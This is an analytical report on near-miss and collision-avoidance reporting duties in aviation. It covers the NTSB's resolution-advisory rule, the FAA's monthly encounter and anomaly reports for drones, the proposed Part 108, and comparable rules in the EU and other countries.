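An operator must notify the NTSB "immediately, and by the most expeditious means available". Operators could telephone or use a link on the NTSB's website that opened a blank email. The NTSB proposed an optional web form in the Federal Register (2010) and expected it to take ten minutes to complete. The person filling it in would first confirm that the event fell within the rule, then give the flight, aircraft type, time, place and altitude, the air traffic control facility and radio frequency, and a short description of the RA.

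The form needed clearance under a law meant to limit government paperwork. The NTSB was still seeking approval for a web form in *Plan for Information Collection Activity* (2016), more than six years after its first notice. By then, the form covered every kind of serious incident.

According to Rosenkrans, the NTSB received about 950 RA reports between 8 March 2010 and 8 March 2011, far fewer than the many thousands predicted. Investigators thought 260 of them (27%) deserved a closer look. They opened full investigations into seven events from those 12 months and two earlier ones.

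Haueter said there had been "a lot of over-reporting", meaning that people had reported RAs when they did not have to. Since every RA in class A airspace was reportable, most of the unnecessary reports presumably came from lower altitudes, where crews had to judge the risk. At least some crews who were unsure therefore seem to have reported, but we cannot tell from this how many others were unsure and did not. Rosenkrans adds that polite reminders got operators to comply, so some had evidently failed to report events that the NTSB knew about from another source.

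The reports showed no trend and no places where RAs were unusually common. Haueter found the events much like those the NTSB had seen before, and expected refining the process to take a long time. The most useful findings came from investigating individual cases.

The most prominent case was at Minneapolis in September 2010. An Airbus A320 and a small Beech 99 cargo aircraft took off from parallel runways into low cloud. The controller told the Beech pilot to turn left after takeoff and assumed the turn had happened, but the pilot flew about two nautical miles first. The A320 was also turning left, which put the aircraft on crossing paths. Its crew got a resolution advisory (RA) and climbed at once, which averted a collision.

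About a minute later, the same controller gave the Beech an instruction that brought the two aircraft too close together again, 500 feet and 1.23 nautical miles apart. Nobody had reported that second event, and the NTSB found it only by investigating the first. The NTSB also compared the incident with a similar one involving two airliners on the same runways that November.

The effect of the NTSB's involvement is harder to determine. The FAA investigated separately, and controllers received three new local directives before the NTSB had finished. Rosenkrans argues that investigating single incidents can reduce risk quickly, though sometimes only locally, while large-scale data analysis may take years. The Minneapolis case fits that description, but the FAA might well have issued the directives even without a report to the NTSB.

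In the other case, a Boeing 737 and a Gulfstream business jet crossed about one nautical mile and 300 feet apart in class A airspace over Worton, Maryland, in March 2010. The controller was trying to place the Gulfstream more than five miles behind the 737. The NTSB found that the controller had given the Gulfstream a bad heading and descent. It also blamed the FAA's training program for certifying a second controller on the same sector to work without immediate supervision, despite that controller's continuing performance weaknesses.

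In both cases, investigators following up on the RA found mistakes on the ground, and neither probable fault was in the collision-avoidance equipment. A regulator that used RA reports only to judge the equipment would have missed these mistakes.

### How the NTSB narrowed the rule

In December 2011, the NTSB (2011) proposed that operators in class A airspace should no longer have to report an event if the only RA was "monitor vertical speed". This RA usually lets the pilots continue as they are, as long as they avoid certain rates of climb or descent. Investigators had reviewed many events and found that it typically occurred when there was no risk of collision. If the situation got worse, the system would issue another RA telling the crew to climb or descend, and the operator would still have to report that.

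Exempting "monitor vertical speed" resolution advisories (RAs) would have been a sensible way to exclude low-risk events, because the equipment determines which RA it issues and nobody has to judge the danger. But the exemption relies on the equipment to detect when an encounter is getting worse. If it continued to display "monitor vertical speed" when it should have issued a climb instruction, the operator would have no duty to report one of the failures that the NTSB most needed to know about. An investigator could reduce this problem by checking a sample of the excluded events.

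In December 2015 the NTSB removed the separate duty to report RAs in class A airspace entirely, rather than adopting the exclusion. The NTSB (2015) said it had expected the reports to show whether the equipment was working properly and whether crews were getting improper RAs. It said that collecting the reports had been "educational" and had helped its staff understand how effective the equipment generally was and which types of encounter were likely to cause RAs. The notice gives no counts, no list of those encounters and no estimate of how often RAs were improper.

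Pilot and airline associations supported the change in informal discussions. The NTSB used a fast procedure for uncontroversial amendments, under which a single adverse comment would have stopped the rule from taking effect. It received no comments, and the change took effect on 16 February 2016 (NTSB, 2016).

The wording has not changed since. The eCFR text of 13 October 2026 requires a report of an RA on an instrument flight if "compliance with the advisory is necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision". The FAA repeats this requirement in its 2024 guidance for crews. It adds that an RA does not by itself require a near midair collision report, and that reporting an RA does not count as filing that report.

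### Was the broad duty worth keeping?

Filing the reports seems to have taken operators little time. At ten minutes each, 950 reports would take about 158 hours, or roughly four weeks of one person's working time across the whole industry. This leaves out the time airlines spent reviewing events internally and NTSB staff spent screening the reports, which was probably greater. Finding 27% of reports worth a closer look doesn't seem bad for a trigger that was meant to be broad. However, neither Haueter's figures nor the 2015 notice separates the class A reports from the rest, so the class A duty might have produced most of the useful reports or very few of them.

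The rule's main advantage was that investigators could check whether operators were complying. Every RA in class A airspace was reportable, so they could compare the reports with RA broadcasts and look for missing reports. Checking compliance is much harder under the "substantial risk" test, because an operator can explain a missing report by saying the risk was not substantial.

In 2010 the NTSB had also said that the reports would help test how well the FAA's own reporting worked. This was one of its strongest arguments for the rule, given the documented failures at the FAA. The class A reports were well suited to that test because they did not depend on anyone's judgment of the danger. But the 2015 notice gives no result from any such comparison, so it is unclear whether the FAA's reporting had improved or the NTSB no longer needed this check.

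The narrower rule could miss an incident like Worton. In 2010 the RA was reportable because it happened in class A airspace. Today the crew or the airline would have to decide whether following the RA had averted a substantial risk. Since the aircraft passed a mile apart, they might reasonably decide that it had not, and the NTSB might never learn about a training problem that could cause a worse error later.

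The number of reports is now also harder to interpret. A fall could mean that there are fewer dangerous encounters, or that operators are counting fewer encounters as dangerous. The NTSB's forecasts for its web form do not help much. It expected about 280 users a year in *Plan for Generic Information Collection Activity* (2015), before the change, and about 50 in the NTSB notice of October 2016. A narrower duty could explain some of this drop, but the forecasts cover all serious incidents, and the NTSB gave no reason for revising them. Its earlier forecasts for an RA-only form had risen from about 20 users a year to about 120 in *Proposed Information Collection Activity* (2012).

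Automatic collection might have preserved the class A data without the paperwork. The NTSB rejected it in 2008 for lack of receivers, but the FAA now collects the broadcasts. If the NTSB used the FAA's data, it would depend on the FAA for evidence, which it had set out to avoid. Direct access to the raw broadcasts would mostly solve that problem.

### What if software decides to maneuver?

The surviving rule covers resolution advisories (RAs) from an airborne collision avoidance system when the aircraft is on an instrument flight plan. It would not normally apply to a small delivery drone, which would have neither the RA nor the flight plan. The FAA treats detect-and-avoid systems for drones as a separate subject and leaves them out of its guidance on RAs.

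The NTSB wrote its test with pilots in mind, and it is harder to apply to a large drone that carries a version of the airliner system and flies on an instrument flight plan. If the drone's software sends a command straight to the flight controls, it is debatable whether anything has "issued" an advisory or "complied" with it, so the text does not settle whether the maneuver is reportable. Treating it as reportable would be sensible, since the danger is the same whether a pilot or software moves the controls. A drone rule could avoid the problem by basing the requirement on whether the maneuver was necessary, without mentioning advisories or compliance.

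The word "necessary" would still be hard to apply. A cautious designer may have the software maneuver when the risk is far less than substantial, as SpaceX does with its satellites, so the drone's maneuver does not mean that it was necessary. Somebody has to estimate what would have happened if the drone had not moved.

The invented encounter between a drone and a helicopter shows how much this estimate depends on definitions. The software predicted that the helicopter would pass 20 meters above the drone if neither changed course. Suppose their paths cross exactly when seen from above, and errors in the predicted height difference follow a normal distribution. The chance of a collision or a near midair collision can then be calculated from the standard error, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. In this table, a collision means the two are within 3.5 meters vertically, as in the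 Amazon simulations, and a near midair collision means they are within 100 feet.

| Standard error | Chance of a collision | Chance of a near midair collision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 meters | 0.05% | 98% |
| 30 meters | 7% | 59% |

With the more precise sensor, a collision is much less likely but a near midair collision is almost certain. The NTSB's test refers to a risk of collision, so the first column of percentages seems to be the relevant one. It is unclear whether a 0.05% risk, or one chance in 2,000, is substantial, though an airline that accepted it on every flight would soon lose all its aircraft.

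For a drone fleet, an engineer would probably have to choose a cutoff for reporting and write it into the software that screens the logs. This would be more consistent than asking each crew, and a regulator could inspect the calculation. But the company could then control how many reports it files by choosing the cutoff. To compare companies, the regulator would need to set the cutoff itself, or at least require each company to disclose its own.

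The NTSB's examples of a dangerous RA would not apply well to drones either. A reversal is a useful warning sign in an airliner, but the Amazon drone does not change a maneuver after starting it, so it would never produce a reversal. Passing at the same altitude is alarming if both aircraft were supposed to separate vertically, but may be normal for a drone that avoids traffic by moving sideways.

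An airliner's crew hears the RA and can report it after landing, but a drone's operator may not learn of a maneuver until somebody examines the log. The rule does not specify whether "immediately" means after the maneuver or after its discovery. The eCFR text requires operators to preserve flight recordings after a reportable incident, so a company that wrongly decides a risk was not substantial might also let the drone overwrite the log that would show the mistake. A rule for drones should require operators to keep the log of every avoidance maneuver for a fixed period, whether or not they think it reportable.

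## What must drone operators report today?

The NTSB's rule on resolution advisories does not apply to small delivery drones, and US law has no equivalent requirement for drone operators in general. They must generally report only crashes that hurt someone or damage something. Some operators who fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) must also send the FAA a monthly list of their encounters with other aircraft, as a condition of their individual FAA approvals.

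### Accident reports

Most small drones flown for work in the United States come under Part 107, the FAA's rules for drones lighter than 55 pounds. The operator must report a crash that seriously injures someone, knocks someone unconscious or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The Department of Transportation's *FAADroneZone Appendix D* gives the deadline as ten days after the operation. Hobbyists who follow the rules for recreational flying do not have to report crashes to the FAA.

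A drone that dents a parked car can therefore produce a federal report, while one that passes 20 feet below a helicopter produces none.

The NTSB has its own definition of a drone accident, which now requires that somebody died or was seriously injured, or that a drone with an airworthiness certificate sustained substantial damage. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Report User Guide* gives this current version. The certificate requirement replaced a weight limit in 2022. Before then, substantial damage to any drone of 300 pounds or more counted as an accident, and Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.9 Accident reporting* still quotes that wording.

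The change could matter a great deal if the FAA's proposed rule for routine BVLOS flight takes effect. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rule would let drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, fly without traditional airworthiness certificates. A drone of that weight could be destroyed in a crash in a field without meeting the NTSB's definition, although it would have met the definition under the old weight limit. The NTSB could fix this by amending the definition again.

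The NTSB also treats some events short of an accident as serious incidents. Its examples for drones include a true fly-away, a fire in flight, a collision with another aircraft in flight, and more than $25,000 of damage to other objects. So a drone operator has to tell the NTSB about hitting a helicopter in flight, even if the helicopter lands safely with only minor damage, but the list doesn't include near misses.

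Some delivery companies hold Part 135 certificates, as small charter airlines do, so they must also file service difficulty reports, which describe equipment failures and defects, according to the FAA's *AC 20-109B*. Operators flying only under Part 107 do not have to file these reports.

### Who has to file the monthly report

The FAA's main source of routine information about drone encounters is Form 4300-15, the monthly flight report. The agency's web page for the form, *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Monthly Flight Report* (2025), makes it look optional by describing it as a way for participants in certain partnerships and voluntary programs to submit flight data.

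That description is incomplete. In the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Integration*, a statement justifying the paperwork, the agency explains that an operator must file if the approval it flies under includes reporting as a condition. The FAA collects this data from four groups:

- holders of exemptions under section 44807, a law that lets the FAA allow certain drones to fly after assessing their risk
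- public bodies, such as police forces, that fly under certificates of authorization
- holders of Part 107 waivers that the FAA considers medium or high risk
- drone operators with Part 135 certificates

Participants in BEYOND, a program in which the FAA works with eight state, local and tribal governments, must also file reports. Operators outside all these groups don't have to send data, but they may do so through a voluntary program.

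The FAA expected only about 15 operators to file monthly reports, for a total of 180 reports a year, based on responses from the previous two years. GAO counted more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one operator can hold several waivers and the FAA's estimate appears to be about a year older. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that most waiver holders send no monthly report. A total drawn from these reports would therefore cover only a few operators, probably those whose flights worried the FAA most.

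### What the FAA asks about each encounter

The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Monthly Flight Reports User Guide* (2024) tells operators to list each encounter they identified in which the drone came within 6,000 feet horizontally and 500 feet vertically of a crewed aircraft. Each encounter gets one row in a spreadsheet. For the invented encounter in which a delivery drone descended to avoid a helicopter, the row would look like this:

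| What the operator enters | Entry for the helicopter encounter |
|---|---|
| What identified the other aircraft: a cooperative sensor, a non-cooperative sensor or a visual observer | Non-cooperative sensor (the drone's camera) |
| What it was: a crewed aircraft, another drone, another known object or an unknown object | Crewed aircraft |
| Closest horizontal and vertical distances, or the slant range (the straight-line distance) | 0 feet and 164 feet, or a slant range of 164 feet |
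| Number of avoidance maneuvers that onboard equipment made automatically | 1 |
| Number of collision avoidance maneuvers that a person made manually | 0 |

Even if nobody had noticed the encounter at the time, the FAA would learn that a drone had maneuvered and roughly how close it came to the helicopter.

The operator must also enter the month's total flights and flight hours, so the FAA can calculate the number of encounters per flight hour. Operators who use the standard version of the form give these totals for each drone, along with its weight, top speed and endurance. Exemption holders give one total for each approval.

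The distance trigger is wide enough to cover most of the encounters that were difficult for the narrower triggers. Of the five invented encounters used to compare reporting triggers, four would probably belong in the report, including the medical helicopter that a 500-foot trigger left out. The crop duster that the camera never detected would not, because operators have to report only encounters they have identified, and nobody identified that one.

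Even if the crop duster's pilot complained later, the operator would have trouble filling in the first column, because it has no option for an aircraft that the drone's sensors and observers all missed.

The trigger also leaves out the earliest and most cautious avoidance. If a drone turns away from a light aircraft three miles off and never comes within 6,000 feet of it, the operator has no encounter to list. Exemption holders do report how many flights they delayed or cancelled because of nearby aircraft, but this captures only some of the avoidance before takeoff and none by drones already in the air.

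### Details missing from the monthly report

The FAA asks for the "closest horizontal value" and the "closest vertical value" without specifying that both must come from the same moment, so a report could make a successful maneuver look like a failed one. In the helicopter encounter, the two aircraft were only 66 feet apart in height before the drone descended and again after it climbed back to its route, but at both times they were hundreds of meters apart horizontally. An operator whose software takes the smallest number in each column would enter 0 feet horizontally and 66 feet vertically, which most simulations would count as a near midair collision.

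Entering the slant range avoids this mistake but does not show how much of the distance was vertical and how much was horizontal. A slant range of 400 feet could mean that the helicopter passed 400 feet overhead or 400 feet to the side at the same height. A small drone would be well clear of the helicopter in the first case but not in the second.

The encounter rows in the 2024 guide also have no date, time or place. If a helicopter pilot complains about a drone seen on 14 October, the FAA cannot tell from the monthly report which row, if any, describes that event. The report also doesn't show whether one hospital helipad accounts for half of a company's encounters, a kind of pattern that SpaceX's reports do show. The FAA could ask the operator for its logs, but it would first need a reason to be suspicious.

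The row does not record how close the aircraft would have come without the maneuver, or which software version was running. An analyst could count the maneuvers but could not tell which were needed.

Two smaller ambiguities affect the count. The FAA defines a collision avoidance maneuver as one maneuver "or series of maneuvers" during a single encounter, so a drone that descends, turns and descends again has arguably made one, though some operators might reasonably enter three. The column for automatic maneuvers covers only those made by onboard systems, so if ground radar detects an aircraft and ground software redirects the drone without human input, the maneuver fits neither column.

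Operators have until the tenth day of the following month to file. The FAA may therefore not receive a report of a 1 October encounter until 10 November, 40 days later. That is soon enough to spot a pattern, but probably too late to secure radar and voice recordings.

The FAA has since issued a newer edition of the form, dated 31 July 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

### How the form changed after 2021

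An earlier version covered far more traffic. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Monthly Operational Flight Report User Guide* (2021) required operators, "to the extent feasible", to give details of each encounter within 3 nautical miles horizontally and 2,000 feet vertically.

The old horizontal limit of three nautical miles, about 18,200 feet, was roughly three times the newer one, and the old vertical limit was four times as large as the newer one. For a drone flying at 300 feet, the old zone contained about 27 times as much air as the new one, not counting the parts of both zones that would be below ground. A light aircraft passing directly over that drone at 1,000 feet would have been reportable in 2021, but is not under the 2024 guide because it is 700 feet above the drone.

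Narrowing the zone was defensible. Two aircraft three miles apart usually don't affect each other, so the wider zone must have produced many rows about ordinary traffic. The new limits are still much larger than the well-clear distances for small drones, which leaves some room to study encounters before they become dangerous. Reports from different companies should also be easier to compare, because sensors vary less in what they can detect at one mile than at three.

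The FAA removed other things as well. It is harder to see the case for these cuts.

| | 2021 guide | 2024 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter zone | 3 nautical miles and 2,000 feet | 6,000 feet and 500 feet |
| Link to a flight | Flight number leading to the launch date, time and place | None in the encounter row |
| Response to an alert | "Monitor" or "maneuver" | Not requested |
| Closest distance | Range at the closest point of approach | Closest horizontal and vertical values, or slant range |
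| Who or what maneuvered | Not requested | Separate counts of automatic and manual maneuvers |
| Type of object | Not requested | Crewed aircraft, drone, other or unknown |

With the 2021 version, the FAA could see alerts that led to no maneuver. Those records would help show whether a system was alerting too readily or people were ignoring its alerts. The new counts of automatic and manual maneuvers are also valuable, but they don't include alerts that led to no maneuver.

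To reduce the burden on operators, the FAA's teams agreed that operators could report monthly totals instead of listing every flight. The agency estimates that a report takes 30 to 50 minutes to complete. Leaving out uneventful flights makes sense, but operators still fill in a row for every encounter, and the drone's log already contains the time and position. Adding two columns for these would take little extra work and would make it possible to match a drone's record with radar or with the other pilot's account.

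In the 2021 guide, the purpose of the report was to gather flight data "with an emphasis on" detect-and-avoid technology. The 2024 guide omits that phrase, but the FAA's paperwork statement still lists trends in the technology's reliability among the things the agency needs to identify. The form does not collect data on alerts, missed aircraft or detection distances, so the FAA can learn little about reliability from it.

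### Why an automatic maneuver is not an "intervention"

Another column in the monthly report is for the number of flights with "interventions, incidents, or accidents". A reader might expect an intervention to include any time something stepped in to prevent a collision. The FAA defines it as an unplanned event that could affect the pilot's workload beyond normal operating procedures. All the examples involve something the pilot does:

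- holding the drone in the air for a reason other than air traffic
- returning it to base
- aborting the mission because the drone or its systems are behaving abnormally
- using an emergency procedure

If a drone's software steers around a helicopter without any action by the pilot, the maneuver does not count as an intervention. The operator records it in the encounter row, and only if the helicopter came within the distance limits. A pilot who makes the drone wait for traffic to pass has not intervened either, because the FAA's first example excludes holds for air traffic.

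The definition is reasonable for measuring how much attention a drone needs, which matters if one person is to supervise many of them, but it is a bad measure of danger. If a company's pilots used to send a drone back to base whenever an aircraft appeared, and the company then installed software that avoids aircraft automatically, the pilots would intervene less often even if the number of close encounters stayed the same or rose.

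The FAA also asks operators for updates on corrective actions after interventions, incidents and accidents, but not after avoidance maneuvers. If the software turned a drone toward a helicopter, the operator could enter "1" under automatic maneuvers and report nothing more. The event would arguably count as an incident, since the FAA uses that word for anything that could affect the safety of operations, but someone at the company would have to look at the log and classify it as one.

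Operators must give more detail about a "Land Now" event, in which the drone gets out of the airspace by landing immediately. They must state whether the landing was automatic or manual, what caused it and what the company did to make another less likely. If the drone avoids a helicopter by swerving instead, the operator reports only a number. It would be sensible to ask for the same explanation when a maneuver brings two aircraft closer together.

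### The separate report for anomalies

The FAA has another form, the flight anomaly report, for minor malfunctions and other unexpected events. An anomaly must adversely affect the operation but fall short of an accident, an incident or an "occurrence" (another FAA category of abnormal event). Also, either a person or system must have carried out a strategy to limit the problem, or the drone must have left its operational boundaries.

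Operators tick what happened and then fill in the matching sheets. Fourteen sheets cover types of anomaly, such as leaving the planned path, losing the satellite-navigation signal, a failed parachute or a security breach. Another seven cover circumstances such as emergency maintenance or hazardous cargo. No sheet covers a close pass or a failure to detect an aircraft.

An operator could perhaps report an avoidance maneuver as a departure from the planned flight path, since the FAA asks whether the drone strayed more than 50 feet sideways. The Amazon drone may move 30 meters (98 feet) to avoid a collision. But the sheet covers unplanned deviations, and the company could reasonably argue that its drone flew as designed.

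If a drone's camera misses a crop duster, the drone continues along its approved route. It stays within its boundaries, and nothing acts to limit the problem because the failure goes undetected. The event therefore doesn't meet the definition of an anomaly, even if the operator learns about it the next day. A camera breakdown that forces the drone to land does meet the definition. As a result, the FAA may hear about obvious equipment failures but not about silent ones, which are more dangerous.

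For the events it covers, the anomaly report is much more informative than an encounter row. When a drone loses satellite navigation, the operator reports the time, coordinates, altitude, how long the signal was missing, and how the drone responded. Several sheets also have fields for the cause and the corrective action. The FAA already has a workable template for a detailed near-miss report, but would need to add near misses as a fifteenth type of anomaly.

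BEYOND participants and operators whose approvals require event reporting must file anomaly reports. They may instead send the information to NASA's voluntary reporting scheme. The FAA promises not to use the anomaly data to punish operators. It expected 75 reports a year because it assumed 15 filers would each send five, so the figure is not evidence of how often drones malfunction.

The FAA has used the monthly and anomaly reports to estimate how often abnormal events happen, judge whether operations could expand, and assess which precautions work. It removes operators' names and faulty records before sharing most of the data with its other offices. The agency describes these uses but not their results, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has learned from the reports about avoiding other aircraft.

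### What the proposed Part 108 would require

In August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a general rule for low-altitude BVLOS flight. Companies would no longer need a waiver or exemption for routine flights. They would instead apply for a permit for smaller, lower-risk operations or a certificate for larger ones.

The comparison below shows what they would have to report, as summarized in the fact sheet, alongside the current duties of operators with reporting conditions.

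| Event or data | Reports under waivers and exemptions | FAA's summary of Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | Monthly report | Listed |
| Unplanned landings | Monthly report, for "Land Now" events | Listed, including precautionary landings |
| Loss of control or communication | Monthly report for exemption holders, if longer than six seconds | Listed |
| Failure of an automated data service | The service provider files its own monthly report | Listed |
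| Security breaches | Anomaly report | Listed |
| Property damage over $500 | Accident report | Listed |
| Close passes | Monthly report, within 6,000 feet and 500 feet | Not listed |
| Avoidance maneuvers | Monthly report, as part of an encounter | Not listed |

An automated data service, whether outside or in-house, helps keep drones apart from each other and from crewed aircraft. Its failure would be reportable even if no aircraft was nearby. These reports would give useful early warning, but it would be odd to require them and not require reports of near collisions between aircraft.

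A short summary of a 180-page proposal is weak evidence of what the proposal leaves out. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Beyond Visual Line of Sight (BVLOS) Operations* (2025), an assessment of the proposal's effects on privacy, lists the reports under proposed section 108.45 somewhat differently, including "emergency conditions" and "other event information". Either phrase might cover a near miss, but "other event information" could also just mean the $500 damage reports, which have no obvious place elsewhere in that list. The summaries don't settle whether the proposal requires near-miss reports, and the FAA may have changed the wording in the final rule.

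Another part of section 108.45 would require some reports to go to the manufacturer instead of the FAA. According to the FAA's *Service Difficulty Report* (2025), companies with certificates would have to tell the manufacturer about any failure or defect that caused even a momentary loss of control or communication and endangered the flight or might have. The manufacturer, which can best fix a design fault, would have to run a continuing safety program and issue safety bulletins. The FAA could demand the manufacturer's data.

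But a regulator has to know there is something to demand. If five delivery companies each report a similar fault to the same manufacturer, the manufacturer sees the pattern first and the FAA depends on its response. The duty also doesn't seem to cover detection failures, because a drone that flies straight past a helicopter without detecting it is still under control and in communication.

Operators would keep a record of each flight's date, time, path and altitudes. An investigator could use these to find a sudden descent, but not to learn what the drone was avoiding. The records in the FAA's summary do not include sensor tracks or alerts. Proposed equipment requirements would limit the evidence further. According to the Federal Register, the requirement to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position would apply only in the controlled airspace around busier airports or over the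 most densely populated areas, a limit that remains in dispute. Elsewhere, a drone might nearly hit one of these aircraft, such as a crop duster, and have no record of it.

The FAA may collect less information about encounters once BVLOS flights become routine. Operators now report encounters because their waivers and exemptions require it. If Part 108 removes the need for those approvals without requiring similar reports, operators could stop reporting encounters each month just as the number of flights grows. The FAA could prevent this by adding a reporting requirement to the rule or making it a condition of each permit and certificate.

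It is not yet clear which of these will happen. The FAA sent the final rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews regulations, on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, noted that its contents were not yet public. The FAA then missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The main drone industry association was asking for the final rule to explain how existing waiver holders would move to the new system. That transition includes what happens to their monthly reports.

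### Near-miss duties in other countries

Some other countries have a duty to act on drone near misses in their general law, so it applies regardless of the conditions of a particular approval. The table outlines these duties as they stood in 2025. Several of these governments have been revising their drone rules, so operators should check the current text.

| Place | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
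|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | An event that endangered an aircraft or a person, or could have. For drones that need no certificate or declaration, only if it involved a crewed aircraft or caused death or serious injury | 72 hours after becoming aware of it | National aviation authority, sometimes through the operator's own organization |
| United Kingdom | Broadly the same, under law kept from its EU membership | 72 hours after becoming aware of it | Civil Aviation Authority |
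| Canada | A collision or a risk of collision with another aircraft, among other events | The pilot must stop flying immediately and analyze what happened | Nobody automatically. The pilot keeps the analysis for 12 months and gives it to the transport minister on request |
| Japan | The person flying the drone recognizes that there was a risk of hitting an aircraft in flight | Promptly | Transport ministry |
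| Australia | Varies with the class of drone, with fewer reportable events for the less regulated classes | Immediately for the most serious events, with a written report within 72 hours | Australian Transport Safety Bureau |

The EU, British and Japanese rules would cover a small operator that the FAA's monthly report misses, and they require reports within days. But they rely on somebody judging that there was a danger, which is a bigger weakness when software does the flying. Japan's duty depends on a person recognizing the risk, and the European 72-hour limit starts when a person becomes aware of the event, so no report is overdue if a drone dodges a helicopter and nobody opens the log.

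Canada's approach is unusual because it puts fixing the problem ahead of reporting it. The pilot may not resume flying until the analysis is done, which gives the company a strong reason to find the cause quickly but also gives the pilot a reason to decide that there was no risk of collision. Because the analysis normally stays with the operator, ten companies could each find the same fault without the regulator or the other companies hearing about it.

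Combining the American and Japanese duties would cover more than either does alone. The operator would promptly report any encounter that a person considered dangerous, and each month would send the software's record of every close encounter. If the monthly records included the time and place, the regulator could search them for dangerous-looking encounters that nobody had reported.

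## Do people report when a report can be used against them?

A pilot who reports a near miss may be admitting a mistake, and a drone company that reports one may be giving the regulator a reason to withdraw its permission to fly. Both can often avoid trouble by saying nothing. To get the information anyway, aviation authorities have made reporting a legal duty, promised not to punish people who report voluntarily, and installed software that records events whether or not anyone reports them.

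### The European duty to report

The EU relies mainly on a legal duty to report. Since November 2015, *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) has placed this duty on individuals, including pilots in command, air traffic controllers, mechanics, ground handlers, and people who design or build aircraft under official oversight. They normally report to their employer within 72 hours of becoming aware of the event. The employer then has 72 hours to inform the national authority or EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, so a report can take six days to reach a regulator. Countries cannot require reports sooner. EASA's guide to the law, *How will Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 contribute to enhance aviation safety?*, explains that a national deadline of 36 hours would go against the Regulation.

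*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1018* (2015) sets out the reportable events in a separate list. One entry reads, in full, "ACAS RA (Airborne Collision Avoidance System, Resolution Advisory)". A parallel list for air traffic services contains "ACAS RAs", so both crews and controllers must report these events. An authority can therefore compare their reports and see who is failing to report.

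Unlike the current US rule, neither entry mentions a substantial risk of collision. Many other entries apply only if the event "has or could have endangered" the aircraft or a person, which suggests that the Commission deliberately left a similar condition out of these two. An airline could still argue that a nuisance RA is exempt, because the Regulation limits all mandatory reporting to events that "may represent a significant risk to aviation safety". But the list would serve little purpose if crews had to make that judgment for every event on it.

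For simpler aircraft, which presumably include most small drones, the 2015 list has a narrower entry, covering a near collision "requiring an emergency avoidance manoeuvre to avoid a collision". If a drone's camera fails to detect a crop duster and the two pass 20 meters apart by luck, nobody has made a maneuver, and the company could argue that the event did not require one. It could also argue that a routine avoidance maneuver by software is not an emergency. These gaps exist even before the EU's drone-specific limits apply. Authorities may still learn of some encounters from airliner crews, who must report interference from drones.

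The EU requires much more after a report than the FAA does after a drone encounter. Each report must include the date, the location, a narrative and a risk rating. The FAA's monthly encounter rows lack the first three. The employer must then analyze the event. If it finds an actual or potential risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the original report and, in principle, final results within three months. It must also carry out any fix promptly, check that it works and keep staff informed. The authority monitors this process and must act if the fix is inadequate. It also copies the report to a database that regulators across the EU can search, so they could spot a fault that has appeared once in each of five countries.

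The weak point is that the employer decides whether there was a risk. An authority can ask for the analysis of any event it has heard about, but it needs staff with time to ask.

### What "just culture" protects

The EU tries to make this duty bearable through a principle called just culture. Nobody should punish front-line staff for actions that match their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations remain punishable. The European Union turns this into three main protections:

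- An employer may not penalize employees because of what they reported.
- A country may not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that it knows about only because somebody reported it.
- If disciplinary or administrative proceedings start anyway, nobody may use the report against the person who filed it or the people it mentions.

Because of the word "only", the second protection still allows proceedings against a pilot whose violation also shows up on radar or in another pilot's complaint. All three protections lapse for willful misconduct, or when someone seriously disregards an obvious risk and profoundly fails in their professional responsibility. National criminal law takes precedence over the ban on proceedings, and injured people can still sue. Countries may offer stronger protection than the Regulation, so how safe it is to report depends partly on where the pilot is.

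People who intentionally fail to report an event they had a duty to report lose the protection if a colleague's report mentions them. This gives each person involved a reason to file before the others do.

Regulators can also still take any action that safety requires. They might require a pilot to do more training, or they could suspend a drone company's flights until it fixes its software. A suspension would probably cost the company more than a fine.

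### Immunity for near misses, 1968 to 1971

The United States has relied more on voluntary reports. Under an early scheme, the FAA could still discipline someone who reported a near miss if it had other information about the event. The FAA ended that scheme after the Civil Aeronautics Board, another federal agency, found that three years of reports had become predictable and that more would be "merely repetitious of existing data".

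The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that many near misses might be going unreported because people feared punishment, and that the reports the FAA did receive sometimes lacked useful information. To get more reports, the FAA promised that for one year it would take no action against anyone involved in a reported near midair collision, even if the report revealed a violation. The promise covered pilots and controllers and had no exception for recklessness. People could also ask the FAA to keep their names and accounts from the public.

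In July 1969, the FAA published its findings on the near misses reported in 1968. Most of the hazardous ones took place in crowded airspace near large airports with air traffic control, according to the FAA's official chronology, quoted in *FAA History Lesson* (2007) on Get the Flick, a former controller's blog. About two weeks later, the NTSB published a study of the 38 midair collisions of 1968. Most of them happened in uncrowded airspace, at or near airports without air traffic control. All 71 people who died were in private or other non-airline aircraft.

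This mismatch has two plausible explanations. Pilots at small airfields may have been less likely to report near misses, even with immunity from punishment, or less likely to notice them, which immunity can't change. Or crowded airports may have had more near misses, but crews and controllers there were better at keeping them from becoming collisions. Either way, an agency that relied only on the reports would have concentrated on the wrong airports.

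In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969), the FAA extended its offer of immunity to the end of 1971 so that it could measure the effect of changes it was making in response to the study. It then let the offer lapse because the later reports had confirmed the first year's findings. In *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972), the FAA still encouraged people to report and said that its response would be "of a positive rather than disciplinary nature", but this statement of intent was much weaker than immunity.

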